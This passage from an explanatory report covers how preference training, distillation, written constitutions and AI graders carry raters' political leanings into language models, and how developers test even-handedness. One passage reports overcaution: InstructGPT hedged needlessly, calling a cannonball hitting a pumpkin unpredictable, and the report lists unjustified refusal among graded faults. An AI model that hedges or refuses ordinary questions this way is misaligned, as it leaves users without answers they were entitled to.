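The other two methods fit this pattern less well. PPO moved support less with the wide-gap data than with UltraFeedback, and SimPO did so on two of the three topics. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to features of the methods, such as PPO's penalty for moving away from the SFT model. But they also used a learning rate 20 times higher for DPO than for the other two, and the wide-gap dataset had less than a sixth as many pairs as UltraFeedback. PPO and SimPO may just have had too little training to move support much.

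Results for the models that began with Alpaca add to the doubt about PPO. In these models, PPO raised opposition to climate action by 0.42 when the labels favoured opposition. However, the paper prints identical drift figures for a Llama model and a Qwen model, so at least one set is probably wrong.

The penalty's effect is also unclear. With PPO, a smaller β allowed more drift, as the theory of amplification predicts. With DPO, the researchers report that a smaller β reduced drift, the opposite of what the formula for the optimum implies. The formula may not describe training runs this short well.

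### How much training exaggerates an imbalance

Bhatia and colleagues used labels that all favored the same side, while Liu and colleagues varied the mix, which is closer to a divided rater pool. Liu and colleagues used no raters, but instead took OpinionQA questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They trained models on those answers in 11 proportions, from 0% to 100% for one group in steps of 10 points. They also compared groups by education and religion.

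The researchers trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in five ways: SFT alone, or SFT followed by DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. Every stage before the last used an even mixture. For training, they reworded half of the questions 25 times each. They then tested the models on those questions in their original wording ("covered") and on the other half ("uncovered").

They define a model's agreement with group 1 as

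agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which its answer matches each group's majority answer. If p is group 1's share of the training opinions, then

amplification = agreement − p, when p is above 0.5

amplification = p − agreement, when p is below 0.5

For example, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with SFT and then with DPO, marking the Democratic answer as chosen in 60% of pairs. On the covered questions, the model gave the Democratic answer about three times as often as the Republican one. This put its agreement with Democrats at 0.75 and amplification at 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15. With 40% Democratic labels, agreement with Democrats was 0.24, so amplification toward the Republican majority was 0.40 − 0.24 = 0.16. Training amplified either majority by about the same amount, so an existing liberal lean can't explain the result.

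| Training path | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |

*Average amplification in percentage points, calculated from Liu and colleagues' results for three models and three pairs of groups. The highest possible average is 25.*

On covered questions, all five paths amplified the imbalance on average, as did 44 of the 45 combinations of path, model and pair of groups. On uncovered questions, the models still moved towards the majority in the training data, but usually by less than its share, so the scores are negative.

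Paths ending in GRPO amplified least. GRPO learns from differences in reward between a model's answers, so it has little to learn from if the model gives the same answer every time. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes answers so uniform that a later GRPO stage has little effect.

#### What the agreement score hides

Part of this amplification comes from the score, which counts only a model's most probable answer. A model that gave the Democratic answer a 60% probability on every question would match a 60/40 mixture exactly, but its agreement would be 1.

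Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the models' full probabilities and still found amplification, but less. This version can exaggerate too, because it compares the model with the groups' actual poll answers, which are often close together. If Democrats split 55/45 on a question and Republicans 45/55, a model that copied a 60/40 mixture would again get the maximum score.

The models' certainty is better evidence. Liu and colleagues measured it on a scale from 0, where a model spreads its probability evenly over the options, to 1, where it puts all its probability on one option. When the training data contained an even mixture of opinions, certainty was below 0.25 after SFT alone but about 0.7 after SFT and DPO. A model that split its probability evenly between two answers would score at most 0.57, even on a question with five options. DPO therefore made the models concentrate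 their probability on one side of questions on which the training data were balanced overall.

The amplification formula may explain this. Each question had 25 rewordings, an odd number, so its labels could not split evenly. With the β of 0.1 used here, a 13-to-12 split in the labels becomes about 69/31 at the optimum if the model starts evenly divided.

The experiment shows less clearly that the models learned opinions. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, the effect of the training mixture usually reversed too, so the models had evidently learned partly which option number to print. The experiment is good evidence that training exaggerates imbalances in labels, but weaker evidence about the opinions a model would express in an essay.

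#### Reasoning before answering

Liu and colleagues also trained models to write a short chain of reasoning before choosing an option. Agreement then followed the training mixture closely, with little of the exaggeration seen in direct answers. The models still learned to favour the larger group. They were nearly certain of their answer once they had written the reasoning, so any variety in their answers must come from the reasoning text. Many current models reason before answering, so results from direct answers may overstate amplification in these models.

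### Why balanced labels may not remove a lean

Liu and colleagues tested whether retraining on balanced data corrects a political lean, similar to what a developer might try by recruiting a balanced group of raters. They used 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, whose agreement with Democrats after SFT ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of SFT brought every version to equal agreement with the two parties when between 40% and 60% of the new examples were Democratic. After DPO on balanced labels, the versions' agreement with each party had changed little.

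The formula for the optimum predicts this, because labels split 50/50 give raters' odds of 1, and multiplying the reference model's odds by 1 changes nothing. SFT trains a model to reproduce the new mixture, whereas preference labels change the model relative to its starting point. If a model gives the Democratic answer 99% of the time, the labels must favour the Republican answer by about 61 to 39 to bring it to an even split at β = 0.1. Liu and colleagues likewise found that the most partisan versions needed a clear majority of opposing labels.

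GRPO could make a lean even harder to remove. On the path from SFT through DPO to GRPO, no final mixture restored balance for four of the 11 Llama versions, five of the 11 Qwen versions and eight of the 11 OLMo versions. This path had also amplified new imbalances the least, so a method that amplifies imbalances only slightly may also be weak at correcting them.

Traces of an earlier political lean can also remain after later training reverses it. Some models favoured one party after SFT and the other after a second stage of training. When the researchers halved the parameter changes from the second stage, these models switched about half of the affected answers back. Models that had favoured the same party throughout switched at most 1%. Surveying only the finished models would not reveal this difference.

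These results make a model's politics weaker evidence of its raters' politics. A liberal model could have learned its lean from demonstrations and kept it after training on preference labels from evenly divided raters.

### How a lean passes to another model

Developers often train smaller models on a larger model's answers, a practice called distillation. Liu and colleagues used pairs of Llama-3.1-8B models with opposite leanings as teachers. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions that didn't call for an opinion, taken from sets testing common sense, general knowledge or school mathematics. The researchers then trained three smaller models on the answers.

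The smaller models picked up a little of their teachers' leanings. On covered questions, agreement differed by 63 percentage points between teachers with opposite leanings, but by only 1.5 to 5.6 points between the models trained on their answers. The average difference was positive for all three smaller models, including two from other model families.

Some of this transfer could be a habit of choosing particular option numbers, which the researchers observed in the teachers. They argue that the habit can't explain all of it, because the transfer also occurred with lettered options and with written solutions to mathematics problems. But they measured the smaller models' opinions with numbered options, so the experiment doesn't fully rule out that explanation.

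Raters' opinions can reach models they never worked on through distillation. If one company's raters shift its model's opinions and another company trains a model on that model's answers, some of the shift could carry over. Ordinary demonstrations such as Alpaca's, which include answers on contested subjects, would probably transfer more of that shift than mathematics solutions would.

### What to expect from ordinary preference datasets

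The two sets of results are compatible if labels strongly change a model's opinions only when they compare answers that differ in opinion. Every DPO pair in Liu and colleagues' experiments compared one group's answer with another's, while the answers in most UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF pairs don't differ much in stance. Bhatia and colleagues' DPO results support this explanation directly, although their PPO and SimPO results do not.

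SFT affects how many contrasting pairs raters see. Suppose a developer draws both answers from an SFT model that supports stricter gun laws with probability q and otherwise opposes them. The two answers take opposite sides with probability

2 × q × (1 − q)

Two responses sampled from an evenly divided model take opposite sides 50% of the time. This falls to 18% for a model that supports stricter laws 90% of the time and 2% for one that does so 99% of the time. The demonstrations therefore set the model's starting opinion and limit the raters' opportunities to change it.

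These datasets contain little political material. Ceron and colleagues classified only 1.9% of the documents in OLMo 3's preference data as left-leaning and 0.4% as right-leaning. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) searched UltraFeedback for material related to 32 US Supreme Court cases and found it for only ten. The study found no significant correlation between the stances in that material and those of an OLMo model, but with so few cases it could easily have missed one.

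Having few opinion-related labels might not fully protect a model from raters' opinions. At the exact optimum, the split among contrasting labels matters but their number does not. Liu and colleagues found that mixing five general-knowledge questions with every opinion question only slightly reduced amplification in SFT. The dilution is much greater in OLMo 3's preference data, where other documents outnumber politically slanted ones by more than 40 to one, and perhaps few of the slanted ones belong to contrasting pairs.

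An ordinary preference dataset should therefore affect how readily a model takes sides more than which side it takes. Raters' politics should matter most on issues where the SFT model still gives conflicting answers. They should also matter more when the answers come from several models with different opinions, or when a developer asks for contrasting answers, because raters then have more chances to reward their own side.

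## What raters and automated graders are told to reward

A rater who follows her guidelines may choose an answer she disagrees with. Her label then reflects the developer's idea of a good answer instead of her own opinion. How often this happens depends on how much the guidelines leave to her judgment.

### OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. They told raters to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but usually to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The instructions they published are from the final evaluations, so they only partly show what raters were told when labeling the training data.

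Some of these instructions don't depend on a rater's politics. For example, if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the rater should prefer an answer that rejects the premise. Other instructions need interpretation, such as the rule against "biased language", which liberals and conservatives may apply differently. In borderline cases, raters were told to consider which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant, so their own preferences could affect the choice. The printed excerpt has no rule for choosing between a good argument for stricter gun laws and an equally good one against them.

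A general instruction can still affect how a model handles politics. The researchers who trained InstructGPT told raters to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and they suspect this is partly why the model hedged too much. When they asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. The same hedging could make a model avoid taking sides on gun control, but the researchers did not test this by changing the instruction.

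The researchers also chose raters partly for sharing their judgement. Besides taking the agreement tests described earlier, candidates wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored out of seven, with a rough cutoff of six. Yet a second group of raters, hired without screening, agreed with each other slightly more often (77.3%) than the screened group did (72.6%). Screening evidently didn't produce an unusually like-minded group, at least on the mostly non-political prompts in the data.

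### Rules for contested topics

OpenAI later published part of its guidelines for ChatGPT's raters, whom it calls reviewers. In *How should AI systems behave*, OpenAI says that reviewers "should not favor any political group" and that any bias that still emerges is a bug. It also describes weekly meetings to answer reviewers' questions, which give it a chance to correct their judgement.

The published part covers "culture war" topics, and TechYes' *Openai chatgpt woke criticism culture war rules* quotes some of it. If a user asks for an argument for using more fossil fuels, the model should give one without qualifiers. It should not side with a political party or judge one group as good or bad.

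Under such rules, an answer that sets out both sides of the gun debate should score higher than one that takes a side. But when both answers are partisan, raters may still choose based on their own opinions.

A neutrality rule therefore works best when the model already writes some neutral answers. Suppose it presents both sides 80% of the time and otherwise takes each side equally often. Only 2% of sampled pairs then contain opposing positions, while 32% contain one balanced answer and one partisan answer. If raters follow the rule, their labels mostly train the model to be balanced, and their politics affect only the few answers that still take a side.

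It is uncertain how reliably raters follow such a rule. Ouyang and colleagues called for more research on how instructions change labels, and Coyne made a similar call in 2026.

### When a pool's opinions are a fault

Coyne describes three roles for raters, and each implies a different pool of raters and a different way of handling disagreement. One role is to provide evidence, which he divides in two because a rater can report either on a fact or on what her community thinks.

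| Role | Suitable pool | Handling disagreement | Raters' politics in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who reproduce the designers' choices | A majority verdict is usually enough | A fault, unless the designers share them |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | A majority verdict is usually enough | A fault |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or good judges of those views | Keep the percentage on each side | Acceptable in proportion to their share of the community |
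| Authority to decide | A random, representative sample | Majority rule is one starting point | Legitimate if the sample represents the public |

*The last column applies Coyne's distinctions to political opinions.*

The same model can therefore be faulty under one role and acceptable under another. If a representative pool splits 60/40 on gun control and training at β = 0.1 turns this into 98/2, the model misrepresents the community's views. Under the authority role, however, a developer could defend the result as majority rule.

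Coyne places InstructGPT mainly in the first role, because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. He places Anthropic's early work in the second, because the company let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. A company can't screen raters for agreement with its staff and then present them as independent representatives. He warns that doing so would appear to shift responsibility for the model's behaviour to the raters while the company kept control.

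For political controversies, Coyne recommends the authority role, because reasonable people disagree and no independent standard settles the matter. In his example, representatives decide whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Deciding how a model should behave is different from comparing two essays. A representative group might vote for neutrality on gun control even though most members, shown two partisan essays, would pick the one on their own side. Ordinary preference labels would record only their choice of essay.

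### Principles written by the public

Representatives can write the rules instead of labelling answers. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model compares two answers against a written principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and its choice becomes the preference label. The list of principles is called a constitution, and a developer can change it while keeping everything else the same.

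In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) compared Anthropic's own constitution with one based on public input. They recruited 1,002 US adults, chosen to be representative by age, gender, income and region, and excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on each other's proposals.

The researchers used the votes to sort participants into two opinion groups, then scored each proposal by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it:

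consensus score = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

They kept the highest-scoring proposals until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's constitution. The lowest score that qualified was 0.723.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the process as a kind of majority rule. The objection is only partly right. Each proposal's score was the product of its support in the two groups, and a product of two percentages can't exceed either one, so a proposal needed at least 72% support in both groups to pass. If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one backed a rule, about three-quarters of all participants would support it, but it would score 0.38 and fail. This kept the larger group from outvoting the smaller one, but it didn't protect people who disagreed with most of their own group.

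The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public one put more weight on impartiality, with principles such as choosing the most "unbiased and objective" response. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution, using the same pretraining data, human labels for helpfulness and random seeds for both.

The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of BBQ, a test of whether models rely on stereotypes when a question lacks the information to answer it. On OpinionQA, the two models did not differ in how close they were to liberals relative to conservatives. The public's model scored 2 to 3 percentage points lower with every ideological group, probably because it more often declined to give political opinions. But it was more likely to answer contested factual questions, such as whether the moon landing was faked.

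This suggests that replacing a company's principles with the public's doesn't necessarily change a model's political lean. The study doesn't test what partisan principles would do, since the consensus rule would have removed most of them. Both models could also have gotten the same lean from their shared pretraining data and human labels. The researchers didn't directly measure how closely either model followed its constitution, a gap that *C3AI* (2025) also identifies.

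### What changes when a model supplies the labels

When an AI model replaces a human rater in choosing between two answers, its labels can still reflect human raters' opinions if earlier raters influenced its training. The labels may also reflect the model's pretraining text and the views of whoever wrote its instructions.

A single labelling model may also give less varied judgments than 40 people. The preferences of human raters with opposing politics partly cancel out, but one model's lean recurs throughout the dataset, and training at a low beta can amplify even a slight lean.

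Detailed principles don't remove this influence. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which the company uses in training, replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why its model Claude should act in certain ways, though it kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases (*Claude's new constitution*). The labelling model still has to judge how these explanations apply to a particular pair of answers.

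For *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues gave this constitution to three open models and had each rank candidate answers by how well they fitted it. To find out what the rankings rewarded, the researchers turned the constitution into a rubric of 329 separately scored behaviours, such as overstating certainty. They used 89 of these in their experiments, with the reward

reward = sum of (weight of each behaviour × the answer's score for it)

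The researchers then fitted the weights that best predicted each model's rankings. The constitution discourages sycophancy, so sycophancy's weight should have been negative, but it was negative only for GPT-OSS 20B. It was close to zero for Qwen3 14B and positive for Gemma 3 12B. The same principles apparently produced different incentives depending on which model applied them. Any single weight is uncertain, though, because they estimated 89 weights from about 800 rankings per model, and the fit can divide an effect among related behaviours.

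#### Changing a model's politics through the weights

Explicit weights let a developer change what training rewards without collecting new labels. The rubric had separate items for how fully an answer developed liberal and conservative arguments. The researchers raised the weight on one item and lowered the weight on the other by the same amount. They then selected the highest-reward answer to each training question and trained the models on those answers with supervised fine-tuning.

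All three models moved in the intended direction. They also moved on seven subjects that the political training questions did not cover, including guns and abortion. Gemma and Qwen reached or passed both ends of the political range of the existing models tested for comparison. An AI grader judged each answer's lean by whether liberal or conservative Americans would receive it more favourably. A developer can therefore give a model a political lean without changing its raters.

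Settings that seem neutral can also have political effects. Increasing the reward for helpfulness made some models more liberal, particularly Gemma when the researchers were pushing it strongly towards conservative answers.

#### Keeping a label bias out of the reward

The same team tested whether bias deliberately added to the labels would reach the trained model. They altered labels on job recommendations so that a growing share favoured gender stereotypes. Models trained with ordinary reward models recommended more stereotypical jobs, and the bias spread to their film recommendations. The recommendations changed little when the team used the rubric-based reward.

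The rubric recorded whether a person's gender affected a recommendation, but not which gender benefited, so the reward had no direct way to favour the stereotype. A reward could favour one political side directly, because this rubric scores liberal and conservative arguments separately. If its weights were fitted to human labels, the raters' political lean could appear as a difference between the weights on those two scores, which the developer could at least see and remove.

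### How Anthropic and OpenAI test for even-handedness

Developers also reward neutrality directly. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit written character traits. One trait is answering so that nobody could identify Claude as liberal or conservative, and another is discussing subjects such as gun control without taking sides. This training could hide or overwrite a political lean the model picked up from raters.

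To test the result, Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, each pair written from opposing political perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether a model gave both sides equally helpful answers. Among models available in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. GPT-5 and Gemini ran without the standing instructions that the other models received.

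A high score shows that a model treats opposing requests alike, but the model may still have a default opinion. For example, it could write equally good essays for and against gun control but favour stricter laws when a user asks what it thinks. A model that mirrored each user could also score well. Anthropic separately measured how often answers acknowledged opposing views, and the highest figure it reported was 46%, for Opus 4.1.

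GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5's even-handedness grades 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar test agreed 85% of the time. The two models' grades could agree and still share a political lean. The models sometimes interpreted the task differently. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

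OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, ranging from neutral to strongly partisan in tone. GPT-5 graded answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The three most common faults were one-sided coverage, amplifying a user's slant and stating opinions as the model's own. Amplifying a user's slant is close to user mirroring, while stating opinions could reveal a default lean. OpenAI reports that GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of its earlier models. Emotionally charged liberal questions reduced models' neutrality more than charged conservative ones did, which could reflect a liberal default, uneven mirroring or both.

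OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so this figure is a poor measure of bias in answers about gun control. OpenAI based its grading on its written principles for model behaviour, the *Model Spec* (2025), which acknowledges that the company's released models don't yet fully follow them.

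### Equal approval from both sides

An alternative is to let people on opposing sides judge whether an answer is neutral. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) proposes "maximum equal approval", which means that as many people as possible on each side should think the answer fairly includes their perspective, and that approval should be equal on both sides.

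Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) turned this into a procedure in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They average each side's approval of every available answer. They discard an answer if another has more approval from one side and at least as much from the other. From the rest, they choose the answer with the smallest gap in approval between the sides.

They tested it with 7,434 Americans, who stated their positions on issues such as gun control and rated answers to questions adapted from Reddit posts. The answers included default responses from five models and three kinds of response that GPT-5.4 was instructed to write.

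| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| One paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1 default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

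*Average approval across 20 issues, from 0 to 1.*

The balanced answer came closest to the target on 60% of issues. Four of the five defaults pleased liberals more than conservatives, and the gap was largest for GPT-5.4. Finding little bias in an automated test therefore doesn't guarantee that both sides will be equally satisfied.

People rated one-sided answers much higher when the answers matched their beliefs, but each side liked the balanced answer almost as much as its own. On these averages, a pool of raters would have to be about 78% liberal before its mean rating favoured the liberal answer over the balanced one. The balanced answer would lose this advantage in pairwise comparisons. If all raters picked the answer that their side rated higher on average, a 60% liberal pool would choose the liberal answer over the balanced one 60% of the time.

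Maximum equal approval averages ratings within each side, so the pool's overall lean doesn't matter as long as both sides have enough raters. But this requires the developer to record each rater's position on the issue.

One objection is that equal approval can reward false balance. A participant who disliked the balanced answer on school vouchers wrote that the other side was simply wrong. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that true neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, but supports approximating it. Stray and colleagues limit their target to disputes about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and exclude factual questions, such as whether the climate is changing. People can disagree about where that boundary lies. Who won the 2020 election is a question of fact, but an answer might have to avoid naming the winner to get equal approval from both sides.
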